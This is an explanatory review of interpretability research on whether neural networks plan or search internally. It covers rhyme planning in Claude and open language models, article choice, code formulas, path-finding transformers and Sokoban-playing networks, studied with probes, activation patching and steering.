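| An experimenter can replace the goal | Given a different goal, the same machinery works towards that |

Narrow search requires a comparison, while broad search requires a replaceable goal. A network might accept many goals without comparing anything, so it could pass the test for a replaceable goal but fail the test for comparison.

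Researchers usually test whether a word is decodable by training a probe, a small model that reads the activations, to predict the word that will end the line. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning.

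Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter runs the network on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used a line that ended in "fright" and a version that ended in "fear". When activations from the "fear" run were copied into the "fright" run, the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". A related method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push them towards one idea and away from another.

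### Rhymes in Claude

The Anthropic team broke Haiku's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words in between, as when "like a starving" became "a powerful".

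The team also added features for words that didn't fit. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", adding the feature for "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This worked only when they added the feature at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

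Haiku therefore represents more than one alternative, and an experimenter can replace the word it is writing towards. The experiments don't show that it compares "rabbit" with "habit". The rhyme brings up both words by association, and the more active one could determine how the line ends without the network evaluating either.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports a similar test on a newer Claude model. Its method finds, for each word, the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the method detected "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the "fight" component for "light" and left the rest of the activations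 unchanged, the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

Another test in the paper gave the model a choice between two actions. The prompt listed earlier choices, reported that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, only the representation of the suitable one was strongly active at the end of the prompt. Swapping the two representations reversed the model's choice. The model had evidently represented a decision, but it may have reached it by a simple rule such as "switch after a bad result", without weighing the two strategies.

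All the Claude models in these experiments had further training after next-word prediction, so the results can't show which stage produced the planning.

### Plans that the network doesn't use

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so they have studied open models instead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They don't specify whether these were base models, which have had only next-word training, or versions with further training.

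They first probed ordinary text as a control. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it much more accurately. The line-break probes also outperformed probes one token later, and the gap grew with model size, from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest.

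The probe results suggested that planning was common in the larger models, but the patching results differed. The table shows how often a model switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced all its activations at one position.

| Model | Replacing the first line's last word | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
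| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model made much use of the information at the line break. The others mainly used the word they had to rhyme with. Ma and Rui suggest that attention from the line break to the previous word may carry rhyme information to the line break without any later computation using it.

In the largest Gemma-3 model, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, components that copy information between positions, move most of it. Patching only the route through those heads switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts and varied a lot between pairs.

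Hanna and Ameisen found another plan that was decodable but mostly unused. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original. A story's setting may make some animals more likely than others, which would help a probe even if the model hadn't yet chosen one.

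### Remembering a rhyme and writing towards it

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive verdict than Ma and Rui. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using both the base and the instruction-tuned version wherever both were available. (Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests.) To steer a model from one rhyme sound to another, they averaged its activations over 85 lines with each sound and took

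$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average for one sound. They then added $s$ to the activations at a single token.

When the first line of a couplet ended in "a bird's wing", the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

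They got this result by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. This agrees with Ma and Rui's findings, but Ma and Rui treat a model that keeps using the earlier word as having no plan at the line break. A poet who looks back at "wing" when choosing a rhyme hasn't planned the line. Evidence of planning would have to show that the coming rhyme affects the words before it.

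Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete the rest. If the model tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with a word that rhymes with "night", the words in that line must make the rhyme more likely. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

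A shared topic could explain some of the effect in ordinary couplets. A first line about the night is likely to be followed by one about the moon, which suits the word "light" whether or not the model planned to end on it. A shared topic explains the steered lines less well, because the first lines that preceded them came from couplets with a different rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a different test on instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and found little backward planning. They steered each model towards a new rhyme and had it complete either its original second line or one it had written under steering. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. But Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because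 the only clues are in the line itself.

The internal mechanisms suggest that the rhyme mostly influences the output late in the line. In Qwen-3, features that detect the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its sound. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2 that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affect the output only at certain points in the second line, usually near its end. In four examples, patching those heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering.

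Most open models therefore seem to keep the rhyme available and prepare for it over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen saw signs of this in the larger models they studied, some of which had features for "night" active before the phrase "in the night". When they strengthened such features in ordinary prose, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 wrote a coherent passage leading up to the word about 10% of the time. For example, steering towards "dream" sometimes produced "had a recurring dream".

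### Accountants and dogs

Planning a single word ahead is easier. In Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" test, the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", never "an". Only the model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

When the researchers removed the features for the coming noun, models that had correctly written "an" did worse. When they made those features five times as strong, models that had failed did much better. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the "accountant" feature works partly through features that represent the choice of article.

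Some small models calculated the correct number but did not use it to choose the verb before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they continued with "are 1 dog".

This kind of planning doesn't depend on instruction tuning. Among Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions chose "an" slightly more reliably than the tuned versions. The tuned versions did much better with "is" and "are", which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to the emphasis on maths in further training. Maar and colleagues could change the article in all 23 of their models, base and tuned, by steering them towards a different answer at the end of a question.

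### Competing plans in a base model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for longer plans in code, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature as a plan only if it pointed to a particular later token, and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between that token and the later one, and removed the later token from the output.

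On the carrot couplet, the tuned model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" without any feature that met these criteria. The researchers then took 60 short Python problems that the tuned model could solve. They could classify its solutions to 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 problems in the improvisation group but only 7 of the 13 in the planning group.

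One problem was about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The base model had features that pointed to the "2" in this formula and others that pointed to a minus sign. It followed the minus sign and wrote $1 + 2(n-1)$ instead. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

The base model had no instruction tuning, so both alternatives must have come from next-word prediction. Again, there is no sign that the network scored them, and if it did, the resulting choice was poor.

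The criteria may also be too loose. In the tuned model, the earliest feature that counted as a plan for the "2" was at the word "find" in the instructions, before the text that specified which number to compute. A transformer's activations at a given word depend only on the text up to that word, so they can't contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature may instead have changed the model's general approach to writing functions. The later features for "2" and the minus sign are more convincing evidence of planning, particularly since removing one of them corrected the answer.

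### Useful now, or prepared for later?

Much of this evidence can also be explained without planning. Features that help predict the next word may happen to help with later words too. If a model detects that the carrot poem is about a hungry animal, it can better predict "hunger" now and "rabbit" later. A probe could then find signs of "rabbit" early in the line even if the network had computed only the topic.

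This explanation works well for predictions from ordinary text. Nainani and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues could barely read later tokens from the activations of small models and had only modest success with larger ones. The explanation also fits the choice between "a" and "an", since knowing the noun improves the very next prediction.

It fits the largest Gemma-3 model less well. This model copies the sound of a rhyme to the line break and uses it at the end of the new line, even though the sound does little to help predict that line's first word. Training can produce such preparation because later tokens attend to earlier activations, so training to reduce the error on the rhyming word also adjusts the earlier computation.

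Interventions can't fully separate the two explanations. When researchers replaced the planned ending "fight" with "light" in Claude, the model changed "coming" to "morning", so it was using the planned ending. But "morning" is also a better next-word prediction once the ending is "light". An intervention can show what a representation does in the trained network, but researchers have to change the training to investigate why it produced that representation.

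Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 model, some to predict only the next token and others to predict several tokens at once. If models trained on the next token look ahead only by accident, training them on later tokens should make a large difference. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two groups.

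The task mattered more. The researchers compressed the activations over the prompt into a short code and measured how much information this code contained about the network's state at each later token. When the models wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, the amount fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. When the models had to find a path, it stayed high and sometimes rose.

### Finding paths

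In the path task, the prompt listed the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the route had two points between the start and the goal, the model's activations before the answer contained more information about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal.

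Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. The researchers found that, on problems the model had solved, its activations also contained information about the correct route it hadn't written. They showed this with the ratio of that information to information about the decoy.

| Training | Ratio, short routes | Correct answers | Ratio, long routes | Correct answers |
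|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.6 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.3 | 88% | 1.8 | 85% |

A ratio of 1 would mean the unused route was no more detectable than the decoy. All the ratios are higher, so these networks keep some information about more than one good route, even when they are trained only to predict the next token. But the researchers measured correlations and didn't intervene on the activations. A network might, for example, mark every point from which the goal is reachable, and so cover both routes without comparing them.

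### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards on eight-by-eight grids with four boxes. Its designers hadn't given it a search procedure or a model of the rules. The network is recurrent and runs its three layers three times before each move.

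The network's activations form a grid that matches the board, so the researchers could test what the network represented about each square. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto a square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. A probe with just 160 parameters that was given only one square's activations did far better than probes that were given the board. The network had therefore computed much of what it was going to do, which a simple probe couldn't have computed from the board.

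Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a short, blocked route, then changed to a longer one. In another, the network reassigned a box to a different target.

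The paths also affected what the network did, as the researchers could make it form and carry out different plans by altering the representations. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to play better when given extra computation before a move. Extra computation can help a network with an unfinished plan, but it would do little for one that only had fixed responses to positions.

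Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban network that had also learned from rewards. Certain groups of activations store future moves. The connections between them encode how each action changes a position (moving right, for instance, leads to the next square on the right), and the network uses this partial model of the game's rules to extend a path. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path develop. The researchers call this a form of backtracking.

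Together, these studies show a network representing possible routes, testing them against the layout of the board and abandoning some that fail. That is search in the narrow sense, though the network seems to repair a partial plan rather than rank many complete ones. In the broad sense, its search is only partly retargetable. The network has to take the targets' locations as input because they change from puzzle to puzzle, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it could use the same search process for a goal other than getting boxes onto targets.

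The evidence from chess is older and less complete. Nainani and colleagues describe a 2024 study of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program. In that study, Jenner and colleagues used probes to read the best moves from the network up to three plies (single-player turns) ahead. This bears on the earlier dispute about whether AlphaZero's network searches when its tree search is off. It suggests that a chess network can look ahead by itself, but a network could represent the best line of play without having considered worse ones.

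### Are puzzle networks more like searchers than language models?

The evidence for comparing alternatives is much stronger in Sokoban than in text.

| Network | Training | Alternatives | Compared against a goal? | Can the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, on rhymes | Next-word prediction, then further training | Two possible rhymes | Not shown | Yes, the last word of a line |
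| Gemma-2, on code (Nainani and colleagues) | Base and tuned versions | Two formulas, in the base version | Not shown | Not shown |
| Path-finding transformers (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Next-token or several-token prediction | Two routes, from correlations only | Not shown | No, start and goal are fixed |
| Sokoban network (Bush and colleagues) | Rewards | Routes that it revises | Yes, it abandons blocked routes | Yes, the positions of the targets |

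Rewards probably don't explain the whole difference. Vendrov expected search to be more likely in recurrent networks and in domains where simple rules don't work well, and the Sokoban network meets both conditions. The path-finding transformers also suggest that a demanding task can produce some planning without rewards.

Plans are also easier to find in a game. A Sokoban plan consists of moves on squares, so researchers can list in advance what to look for. Nobody has an equivalent list for an argument or a short story, and a language model could be comparing ways to continue one in a form that no current probe would detect. Researchers often study rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an" because they know which later word matters.

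The planning that researchers have found in text generation looks more like separate skills than one general planner. In Gemma-2, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen similarly conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common cases that affect the training loss most. This counts against Wentworth's expectation that a few general parts would serve many goals, at least in models of this size. A general planner could still appear at larger scales, since planning increased with size in most of the experiments and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than these open ones.

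Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning may develop slowly under next-word prediction because the training text supplies the right article even when the model failed to predict it. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The comparisons between base and tuned models don't test this directly, because instruction tuning can include training on answers the model didn't write as well as reinforcement learning on its own.
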